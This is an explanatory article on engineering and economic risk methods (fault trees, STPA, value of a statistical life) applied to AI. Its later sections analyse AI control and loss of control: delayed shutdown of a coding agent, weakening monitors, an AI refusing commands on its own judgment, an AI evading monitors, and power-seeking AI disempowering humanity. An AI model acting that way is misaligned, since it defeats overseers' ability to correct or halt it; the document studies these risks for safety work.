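# Engineering and economic frameworks for analysing and evaluating AI risks

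## What a risk analysis asks, and the terms it uses

Risk analysis is the systematic study of what can go wrong with a technology, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. Engineers developed its methods on reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Economists use related methods, chiefly cost-benefit analysis, to decide whether reducing a danger is worth the cost. Researchers and regulators now want to apply both to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that specialists have not agreed on what it would be.

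Much of the vocabulary comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk analysis answers three questions, namely what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answers form a list with one line for each scenario, or possible course of events. Each line contains a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. They defined risk as the whole list, written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

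### The terms, applied to a household boiler

Take a gas boiler in a family house, with invented figures that keep the arithmetic easy.

| What can happen | Probability per year | Property damage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler stops in a frost and the pipes burst | 1 in 50 | $5,000 | 0 |
| The flue leaks carbon monoxide into a bedroom | 1 in 100,000 | none | 1 |
| Gas collects in the kitchen and explodes | 1 in 1,000,000 | $400,000 | 2 |

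A **hazard** is a source or state that can lead to harm, such as gas in a pipe. **Harm** is the resulting damage or injury, such as a flooded floor or the death of someone asleep. **Risk** includes what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be, so it can't be determined from the hazard alone. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth.

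**Expected loss** is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. The expected property loss is $100 a year from burst pipes and 40 cents a year from explosions. The expected loss of life is 0.000012 deaths a year, or about one death a year among 83,000 such houses.

A **mitigation** is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. If the family buys a carbon monoxide alarm that wakes them in time in nine cases out of ten, the chance of a poisoning death falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, while the chance of an explosion stays the same. The **residual risk** is the risk that remains after mitigation, here 0.000003 expected deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards can make it as small as anyone likes but never zero. They also counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who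 knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk from it.

### Deaths and dollars on one scale

The alarm's price is in dollars, but most of its benefit is in deaths avoided, so the family needs a rate of exchange to decide whether the alarm is worth buying. Economists derive one from what people will pay for small gains in safety. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who are each asked what they would pay to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Their average answer is $100. Across the group, that reduction means one fewer expected death. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, and this sum is the **value of a statistical life**.

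The name "value of a statistical life" often misleads people. The figure adds up what many people would each pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, when nobody knows which of them would otherwise have died. The EPA states that it does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. It also says its rules typically change people's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Economic models of AI catastrophe therefore have to address whether a rate observed for such small risks still holds for large ones.

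Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from choices people already make, such as buying smoke detectors or optional safety features for a car. Much of the evidence comes from wages. If workers want $1,000 a year more to take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, they are valuing a statistical life at $10 million. The weakness of this method is that, as Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* notes, wage studies leave out retired people and everyone else outside the labour force. Official figures are nonetheless near the $10 million in this example. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes.

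At $10 million per expected death prevented, the alarm's reduction of 0.000009 expected deaths a year is worth $90 a year. That is well above the cost of an alarm at $10 a year, but far below the cost of a monitoring contract at $2,000 a year.

By the same arithmetic, a carbon monoxide death now has an expected loss of $100 a year (1 in 100,000 times $10 million), exactly the same as burst pipes. Expected loss therefore hides the difference between a rare death and a frequent nuisance. Many engineers accept this and define risk as probability times consequences, which gives it a unit such as euros per year, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook. Kaplan and Garrick rejected that definition and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They would keep the list and use it to draw a curve showing, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering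 at least that much. For the boiler, the chance of one death or more is 11 in a million a year, and the chance of two is 1 in a million.

Nobody can judge whether a risk is acceptable by looking at the risk alone. A sensible person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and not even then if they could remove it at little cost. The engineer's list of risks therefore always informs a decision about costs and benefits, which economic frameworks help to analyse.

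### Where the two traditions come from

The economic side of risk analysis comes partly from Cold War military planning. In 1950 the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, finished a study of how best to bomb the Soviet Union. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, recounts that its analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers, looking for the most damage within a fixed budget. They gave the lives of the aircrews zero weight because they saw no way to quantify them. They concluded that the Air Force should send large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. RAND's economists kept worrying about how to weigh such losses, and in 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed valuing small changes in risk instead of whole lives, an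 idea he gave the unfortunate name "value of statistical life".

Presidential orders made cost-benefit analysis a routine part of American rule-making. McCabe (2026), in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, traces the requirement to Ronald Reagan, who in 1981 told agencies to act only where a rule's potential benefits outweighed its potential costs, as far as the law allowed. Bill Clinton's 1993 order, still in force, also directs agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify. The practice is in dispute again. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency's stated reason was that the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than was justified. McCabe, who helped write air-pollution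 rules at the agency under Barack Obama, objects that officials will now have no clear way to compare costs with health. The bombing study supports her objection, since a loss that analysts decline to price can easily be counted as zero. But false certainty is also a real fault, and it had already caused problems for reactor engineers.

Their founding document is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, numbered WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had published a report in 1957 with alarming estimates of the damage a major accident could do but no credible estimate of how likely one was. An update in 1965 found even worse consequences, and the commission did not release it. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the study, describes what followed. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update, and the commission refused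 but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led more than 50 people on the study for three years. They used fault trees and event trees, diagrams that break an accident into smaller failures whose rates engineers can estimate, and produced the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor.

The problem was how the results were presented. In 1974 the commission's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods in 1978 but concluded that its team had understated the uncertainties and that the executive summary claimed far too much. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by then the regulator, withdrew its endorsement of that summary. Two months later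 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant losses and operator errors as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The agency's historian, Tom Wellock, writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that the accident rescued their work. The study's list of scenarios had held up better than officials' confidence in its headline odds.

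### Chance, and not knowing

Poker was the wrong comparison for a reactor because the odds of each are uncertain in different ways. A poker player cannot predict the next hand but, knowing what is in the deck, can calculate exactly how often each hand comes up over many deals. This uncertainty comes from **chance variation**, which specialists call aleatory, and study cannot remove it. In 1974, nobody knew the long-run rate of reactor meltdowns. That uncertainty came from **lack of knowledge**, which specialists call epistemic, and more evidence can reduce it.

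Two boilers illustrate the difference. Decades of records show that an old design kills 10 household members per million houses a year. A new design has no record, but its engineers think there is a 90% chance that its rate is 1 per million and a 10% chance that a flaw raises it to 91 per million. The two designs are equally dangerous for a single family, because 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 91 is also 10 per million. If each were installed in a million houses, the old design would kill about ten people a year, while the new one would probably kill about one but would have a 10% chance of killing about 91. Testing the new design before it is sold could show which rate is correct, whereas more testing of the old one would reveal almost nothing new.

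Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Their fuller definition of risk gives each scenario a range of possible frequencies and assigns a probability to each frequency. They rejected the complaint that probability is useless without data, arguing that when data are scarce there is nothing else to use. They also claimed that two rational people with identical evidence must assign identical probabilities. That may be true, but analysts rarely have identical evidence, and the claim offers little help when they disagree about what counts as relevant experience.

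For AI, most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. There is little historical record, and outside researchers often cannot inspect the systems that developers hold. The most fundamental reason is that developers do not design the internal logic of these systems. A boiler's designer chose every part and can say what it does, whereas an AI developer lets an optimisation procedure adjust billions or trillions of internal values until the system performs well on its training data. Observing such a system in the laboratory gives only limited assurance about how it will behave elsewhere.

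### Why AI is harder than a reactor

Touzet and colleagues argue that an AI system's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. They object to the common shortcut of reporting a system's score on a capability test as its risk. In the boiler example, a high score on a hacking test corresponds to the amount of gas in the pipe. To get from that score to an estimate of risk, an analyst needs a **risk model**, an explicit set of causal paths from hazard to harm, with a likelihood and a severity for each. Engineers know how to build risk models for reactors, but three features of AI make the job harder.

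AI systems have an open-ended range of abilities. A reactor makes heat, and its engineers can, with effort, list the ways that can go wrong. A general-purpose model, by contrast, drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, and its users keep finding new uses for it. Jackson and colleagues identify this open-endedness as the main obstacle, because analysts can specify and bound failure modes in nuclear and aerospace work but cannot do so for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

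AI systems also change fast between versions. Rasmussen's team could spend three years analysing reactors that would still be running when the work was finished. Over a similar period, an AI developer may replace its leading model several times, and each replacement can do things its predecessor could not, so a good safety record for one version is weak evidence about the next. Cybersecurity has the closest thing to ready-made methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that analysts designed them for human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

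Finally, the harm depends on users, attackers and defenders. Unlike a leaking flue, a criminal with an AI system may well look for the weakest target. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempted fraud succeeds from 1 per cent, using the tools available without it, to 2 per cent. Analysts call this increase **uplift**. If ten people make an attempt each year, the expected result is one extra fraud in ten years. If a thousand people do, it is ten extra frauds every year, even though the model and its test score are the same. If banks also use the model to catch frauds sooner, the number of successful frauds could fall.

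## Finding the hazards

The list of scenarios at the centre of Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk is only as complete as the search that produced it. If nobody thinks of the flue, carbon monoxide will be missing from the list, however careful the arithmetic. When people who know a system are asked what worries them, they tend to name accidents they have already seen or read about, so engineers use procedures that take a group through the whole system in order. In failure modes and effects analysis, the group works part by part, and in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), it works flow by flow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers have recently begun to try on AI, the group follows the commands and signals that keep a system under control.

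### Part by part

In **failure modes and effects analysis** (FMEA), analysts start from a list of the system's parts. They write down each way a part can fail and how that would affect the rest of the system. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and work on the failures with the highest numbers first. Part of the table for the household boiler might look like this, with invented scores:

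| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump seal wears | Water drips on the floor | 3 | 7 | 4 | 84 |
| Flue joint cracks | Carbon monoxide enters a bedroom | 10 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
| Gas valve leaks | Gas collects in the kitchen | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

If the family followed these numbers, they would replace a dripping seal before looking at a crack that could kill someone asleep. Multiplying the scores makes little sense because they are ranks, and a severity of 10 doesn't mean twice the harm of a severity of 5. Multiplication works for expected loss because probabilities and dollars are amounts, so twice the probability means twice the expected loss.

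Occurrence scores make the problem worse. If each step up the scale represents a tenfold increase in frequency, going from 1 to 2 doubles the product, but going from 9 to 10 raises it by only 11 per cent. The thousand possible combinations of scores also give only 120 distinct products, so very different failures often get the same one. A team can avoid most of these problems by keeping the three scores separate and dealing with every potentially lethal failure first, whatever its product.

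Going through the parts is still worthwhile without the multiplication. But according to Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook sets out the rival STPA method, it assumes that each part works independently of the others and behaves the same alone as in the whole. It also assumes that there are no feedback loops and that analysts can study interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines, but argue that they no longer hold for systems full of software.

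It holds even less well for AI because a neural network is hard to divide into working parts, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out. An analyst could write an FMEA for the servers and access controls around a model, but the model itself would be a single row in the table.

### Flow by flow

A **HAZOP** team works from a drawing of a plant, usually a chemical one, and states what should flow through each section of pipe. It then applies a fixed set of guide words to that intended flow to identify possible deviations, and asks what could cause each one, what would follow, and what already protects against it.

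| Guide word | Deviation in the boiler | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No gas reaches the burner | The house goes cold and the pipes may freeze |
| Less | Too little air reaches the flame | Carbon monoxide forms |
| Reverse | Wind pushes exhaust back down the flue | Carbon monoxide enters the house |
| Late | The spark comes after gas has collected | A small explosion inside the casing |

A team using guide words can find hazards that a list of broken parts would miss. For example, a flue in perfect condition can still send exhaust indoors on a windy day.

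The same words apply to the flow of warnings inside an AI company, such as alerts from an automated monitor to the employees who review them. If no alerts arrive, reviewers may take the silence for good news. If more arrive than they can read, they can miss a serious one. If an alert arrives too late, the damage has already happened.

Guide words only work when the intended behaviour is stated, though, and nobody has written down the correct output of a general-purpose AI system for every request. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using HAZOP to analyse an AI laboratory, arguing that it assumes process steps with a clear design intent and does not allow for an adversary.

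### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander had to slow its descent with engines and shut them off the moment it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the touchdown. As Leveson and Thomas describe it, the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it into the software's requirements. The software, which was running early to spread the load on the processor, registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs, sensors, engines and software all did what their specifications required, so an engineer looking for a failed part would not have found one.

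**STPA** was developed in response to such accidents. It treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe as long as its controllers, which may be people, computers or whole organisations, keep it within certain limits. STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The analysis has four steps, illustrated below with a landing aircraft.

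Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and then identify the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that designers can prevent and that would lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. Designers can stop a nuclear plant from releasing radioactive material, for instance, but they cannot control the wind direction. For the aircraft, one hazard is leaving the runway. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that the aircraft must stay on the runway. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards and warn against naming components in them, because an entry like "brake failure" restricts the search to one cause from the start.

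Next, the analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The pilots command the flight software, the software commands the thrust reversers that slow the aircraft, and switches on the landing gear signal whether the wheels are bearing weight. Each controller also has a **process model**, its internal representation of the state of whatever it controls.

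In the third step they take each command, which STPA calls a control action, and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

1. The controller does not give it when it is necessary. The aircraft is on the ground but the reversers stay shut.
2. The controller gives it when it is dangerous. The reversers open in the air.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order. The reversers open when most of the runway has gone.
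4. The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. The reversers close while the aircraft is still moving fast.

Finally, the analysts check each part of the loop for causes. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow, and the weight switches did not activate. The software therefore kept the reversers shut, as its designers intended for an aircraft in flight. The pilots, who expected the reversers to open as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner. The power pushed the aircraft forward, and it ran into a highway embankment. The pilots' beliefs and the software's data about the aircraft's state were both wrong. Better feedback to the pilots or the software might have prevented the crash, but replacing a part would not have.

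### Loss of control as a problem of feedback

Some AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that do serious harm. Others use it for anything from a brief malfunction to people gradually surrendering decisions to machines. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to organise these concerns using STPA. They took the simplest useful control loop, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system already in operation, and listed the ways AI could undermine each part of it.

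Several causes of these hazards lie with the supervisors. Rules may be missing because regulators have not kept pace, or they may suit an older system. A company may relax its precautions after a year without accidents because it concludes they were unnecessary. It may also depend on the AI system for income or an essential service, so its managers may leave the system on even when they know they should switch it off. An FMEA would miss this problem because the shutdown switch itself works.

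Hazards can also arise when supervisors misunderstand the system. Their safeguards will be too weak if they underestimate its abilities, and they will rely on it for work it cannot do if they overestimate them. Even an accurate understanding can become outdated after an update without anybody noticing. When a system acts faster than people can respond, supervisors have to predict its behaviour instead of reacting to it, and predictions about complex AI systems may be poor.

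Barrett and colleagues also discuss AI systems that do not obey a command. The worrying case is a system whose goals differ from those its designers intended. They include a less obvious case, in which the system understands the situation better than its supervisor and refuses a command because obeying it would create a hazard. Supervisors who saw only the refusal might struggle to tell which case they were facing.

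The resulting table can be read in both directions. A safety engineer can start from a hazard and look up possible causes, while a policymaker can start from a property of AI, such as its speed, and see which hazards it contributes to. As a trial, the researchers applied the table to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to scan chat messages for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied. The trial suggests that the table is usable but gives little evidence of how well it finds hazards, since the researchers tested their own tool on a system they had made up, without comparing the tool with any other method.

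The scope is also narrow, excluding groups of interacting AI agents, systems that modify their own training, and malicious people, which feature in many of the most serious scenarios. Barrett and colleagues defend control diagrams for very capable AI by noting that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands that is collectively more intelligent than any one person. They concede that AI may differ in its speed and in how far deception can scale. They add that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, drawing the diagram could help its designers see that they should not build it. That depends on the designers recognising the problem, and the diagram shows a "shut down" command in the same way whether or not the command would work.

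### One laboratory, three methods

Carlucci and colleagues studied a more specific setting, an AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They based this generic company on the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and Californian and European law. They assumed that it already had monitoring, human review of code and limits on what the agent could do. In their definition, the company loses control when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

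They began with a written description of how the company should run and applied Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that engineers have so far only described. The analyst turns the description into a table of controllers, actions and feedback, and looks for empty boxes. The published material gave them 15 controllers and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. It was fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but thin on who was in charge of them. For four important actions it named nobody responsible:

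- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter;
- pausing or restricting the AI if confidence in it drops;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

One executive could approve early internal use of a model before a full audit, but the documents named no one who could scale that use back. Real companies may well have given people these jobs without saying so. Still, California's law on frontier AI already requires the risk assessments and the quarterly summaries, so outsiders have good reason to expect companies to name who is responsible for them.

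The STPA analysis covered three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the AI agent itself. One of its eight hazards was that safeguards do not match the abilities of the model in use. One unsafe control action was that the safety team shuts down a running agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. In the analysis, this happens because the team sees the problem but has to wait for approval, or because the warning is sitting in a queue. According to public accounts, human review happens about half an hour after an agent's session ends, while some sessions last for hours or a day, so the shutdown could come too late even if every employee followed the procedure.

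Delay of this kind is a design flaw. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for well-designed systems whose daily use changes. Analysts divide the work into activities, note how much each one normally varies, and consider what happens when several drift towards the edge of the acceptable range at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues used six activities and found four patterns.

In the first pattern, all the controls loosen gradually. Staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all respond to the same pressure for productivity, so controls that should back each other up weaken together. In the second, the company installs a new model overnight while its monitors are still set for the old one. In the third, the agent writes so much of the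 company's code, tests and documentation that its habits become the standard for judging its later work. In the fourth, reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and end up checking that the two match instead of judging the code independently.

These patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed them inside a company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how they should work. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an AI system that is trying to evade its monitors. To their credit, the researchers report discarding two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was just ordinary software maintenance.

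They also declined to rank their hazards, because a ranking based on public documents would give a false impression of precision. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. Both positions are reasonable. A company needs a ranking because it cannot fix everything at once, and it can produce one from its incident records and workload figures, which outside researchers lack.

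### Starting from what the AI can do

STPA analysts start from losses and work towards causes, in a system whose boundaries they have drawn. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted a broader search, one that could cover harm to society as a whole. Their **aspect-oriented hazard analysis** divides the subject into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in computer security or psychology;
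- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act;
- impact domains, the people, institutions and parts of nature that could suffer harm.

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. Assessors pick aspects from this tree and examine them in three ways. They imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else fixed, and look for harms that become possible. They consider harm from both competence (the system succeeds at something nobody should want) and incompetence (it fails at something useful). They also combine aspects in pairs, because planning skill and access to a company's systems, for example, may together allow harm that neither would allow alone.

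Assessors then trace the path between the system and the harm in both directions. Tracing forward, they might start with a slight bias in a system that helps doctors make diagnoses. The errors accumulate with every patient. If many hospitals adopt similar systems, the same group of patients gets worse care everywhere, and a second opinion at another hospital no longer helps. Tracing backward, they might start with the mass manipulation of public opinion and work out what it would require. One requirement would be a detailed model of human psychology, which in turn requires strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. If the backward search leads to an ability that nobody examined on the way forward, the forward analysis has a gap.

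This breadth reduces the depth of the analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Fifty aspects make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. For combinations of three or more aspects, the researchers therefore recommend going through threats that people have already identified or imagined instead of trying every combination, which makes this part of the search close to brainstorming.

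### Do these methods beat a good meeting?

Leveson and Thomas make the strongest claim, that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is a good test because the accident provides a correct answer that does not depend on opinion. But Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook supports the claim by citing presentations at STPA workshops. The comparisons are also with other formal methods, so they do not show how STPA would compare with a few well-informed people discussing the system.

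For AI, Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that the method could identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Carlucci and colleagues say, correctly, that tests of an AI model alone would not have produced their findings. But such tests are easy to beat, since they could never show that nobody is in charge of the access policy. An experienced engineer could probably have named late alerts and overworked reviewers without any method. The missing owners and the missing power to scale back are more impressive findings, because people rarely notice that something is absent unless a form has a space for it. Neither group of researchers ran a better test, which would give two teams the same AI system and the same number of hours, have only one team use STPA, and score both against incidents they had not heard about.

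None of these methods can show that the list is complete. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis can guarantee it, and Wisakanto and colleagues consider a full list of AI harms impossible. Carlucci and colleagues add that other analysts, working from the same documents, would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. A structured method does produce a record that other people can check. The STPA table by Carlucci and colleagues has 28 boxes, covering four ways that each of seven control actions could be unsafe, and 19 are filled. One of the empty boxes is for replacing an AI system's harmful output too late, which seems at least as plausible as shutting the system down too late. The researchers acknowledge that a full analysis would contain more entries, and a critic can see where to add one. Notes from a brainstorming session would not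 show such gaps. Even with the table, the critic would also miss hazards that were left out of the diagram.

In the same study, seven control actions led to about 250 detailed scenarios of some 30 types. The researchers used one copy of a language model to write the scenarios and another to group them, which saved time but, as they acknowledge, may have skewed the selection. If an expert needed 15 minutes to check each scenario, checking them all would take about 62 hours. A system with three times as many control actions might need nearly 190 hours, or under $40,000 at $200 an hour, and analysts would have to repeat much of the work whenever the company changed its model or its permissions. These time and cost figures are guesses, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

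Access to a developer's internal data is harder to get than expert time. Only the developer knows how long its alerts wait, how many exceptions it has granted and how carefully its reviewers read. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The auditor could then compare the diagram with how the company actually works.

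## Estimating how likely harm is, and how large

A hazard search produces the scenarios, which are the first column of Kaplan and Garrick's list. Insurers can easily estimate the probability of a burst pipe because they have seen thousands of them, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Analysts therefore split a rare event into more common steps whose probabilities they can estimate from records, or at least judge, and combine those probabilities mathematically. Rasmussen's team did this for reactors, and most current attempts to do it for AI use the same diagrams.

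### Trees, bow-ties and networks

A **fault tree** starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. If the family's boiler from the earlier example also has an alarm, somebody dies if carbon monoxide reaches the bedroom and the alarm fails to wake them. The gas reaches the bedroom if the flue joint cracks or the wind drives exhaust back down the flue. The alarm fails if its battery is dead or its sensor has worn out. Analysts draw each "and" and each "or" as a gate, and each gate has a formula for calculating the probability of its output from the probabilities of its inputs.

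| Gate | The event happens if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AND | every input happens | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ |
| OR | at least one input happens | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |
| CHOICE | the one route an attacker picks succeeds | c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ, where c is the chance of picking each route |

The AND formula is always correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier events. The OR formula assumes that the inputs are independent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the CHOICE gate for attackers who must commit to one method. For example, a thief who smuggles data out on an insider's memory stick can't also try a hidden network channel without risking exposure.

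Suppose that each year gas gets into the bedroom through a cracked joint in 6 houses per million, and because of wind in 4 per million. The OR gate combines these to give almost exactly 10 per million. If the battery and the sensor are each out of order one time in twenty, the alarm fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.1. The AND gate multiplies the two results to give about one death per million houses a year.

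A **minimal cut set** is a combination of basic failures that is just enough to cause the accident. This tree has four, each pairing one flue fault with one alarm fault. If the family takes the battery out to stop the alarm chirping, a flue fault alone becomes a cut set. Engineers look for such single failures first, which they can do before estimating any probabilities. Requiring two failures gives much less protection than it appears to if one event can cause both.

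An **event tree** runs forwards from a first event. Every safeguard or decision is a fork, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. The probabilities of all the paths must add up to 1, which provides a check on the arithmetic. A **bow-tie diagram** puts a fault tree on the left of one central event, such as an intruder entering a network, and an event tree on the right. Analysts then draw barriers across the lines, on the left to prevent the event and on the right to limit the damage. Many teams use the diagram without numbers, just to see which lines have no barrier.

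In a **Bayesian network**, the nodes are uncertain quantities and the arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of the matching table entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

The network's advantage is that it can represent shared causes. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker completes each of two steps nine times in ten, and an unskilled one once in ten. Averaged over attackers, each step succeeds half the time, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would expect 25 per cent of attacks to succeed. The correct figure is 41 per cent (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01), because attackers who complete the first step are mostly skilled, and so likely to complete the second. The network can also infer causes from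 evidence. Once an attacker has completed the first step, the probability that they are skilled rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

### A worked example: attacks on hospitals

The figures in this example are invented. Criminals attempt 20 attacks a year on one country's hospital networks. In one attempt in five, an AI model gives decisive help, meaning the attack would have failed without it. The hospital's defences then fail in one in ten of those cases. Each successful attack costs $500 million in ransom, repairs and cancelled treatment.

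Each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 chance of succeeding because of the AI model. Twenty attempts a year give 0.4 expected successes and, at $500 million per success, an expected annual loss of $200 million, which is the baseline for judging any mitigation. The OR formula gives the chance of at least one success in a year as 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent, made up of a 27 per cent chance of exactly one and a 6 per cent chance of two or more. The actual loss in any year is therefore either zero or at least $500 million, so a health ministry that set aside $200 million would either not need it or find that it covered less than half the damage.

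All this assumes that the inputs are right. Suppose the analysts are only 90 per cent sure of three ranges: 10 to 40 attempts, a 0.08 to 0.5 chance of decisive help, and a 0.025 to 0.4 chance of failed defences. The lowest values give an expected loss of $10 million a year, and the highest give $4 billion.

Analysts usually handle this with **Monte Carlo simulation**. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors in the three inputs are unrelated, they are seldom all extreme in the same direction. With lognormal distributions (bell curves on a multiplicative scale), about 90 per cent of the results fall between $33 million and $1.2 billion, and their average is about $360 million. The original $200 million, which used only best guesses, understates this expected loss by almost half because the high draws add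 more than the low draws take away.

### Early chains of reasoning about AI catastrophe

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published an early fault tree for AI in 2017. Its top event was a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI system that had improved itself until it was far more capable than people. They based the tree's structure on published arguments about the danger and marked where people could intervene. The tree provided a foundation for estimates, but they left most of the numbers to later work.

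Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, supplied numbers in 2022. He was estimating the chance that AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he split the argument into six premises, each conditional on those before it:

- building such systems is feasible (65 per cent);
- there are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent);
- safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent);
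- some deployed systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways (65 per cent);
- this grows until humanity is permanently disempowered (40 per cent);
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Critics object that multiplying many steps biases the answer downwards, and some call this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1, so every added step lowers the product. Someone who gives each step 0.8 when 0.9 is correct gets 0.26 instead of 0.53 after six steps, and 0.11 instead of 0.35 after ten. Conditional probabilities are also hard to judge. A reader who has accepted the first four premises is imagining an unfamiliar world, in which the fifth may be much more likely than it seems today. A single chain also leaves out other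 routes to the same outcome, which a fault tree would join with an OR gate.

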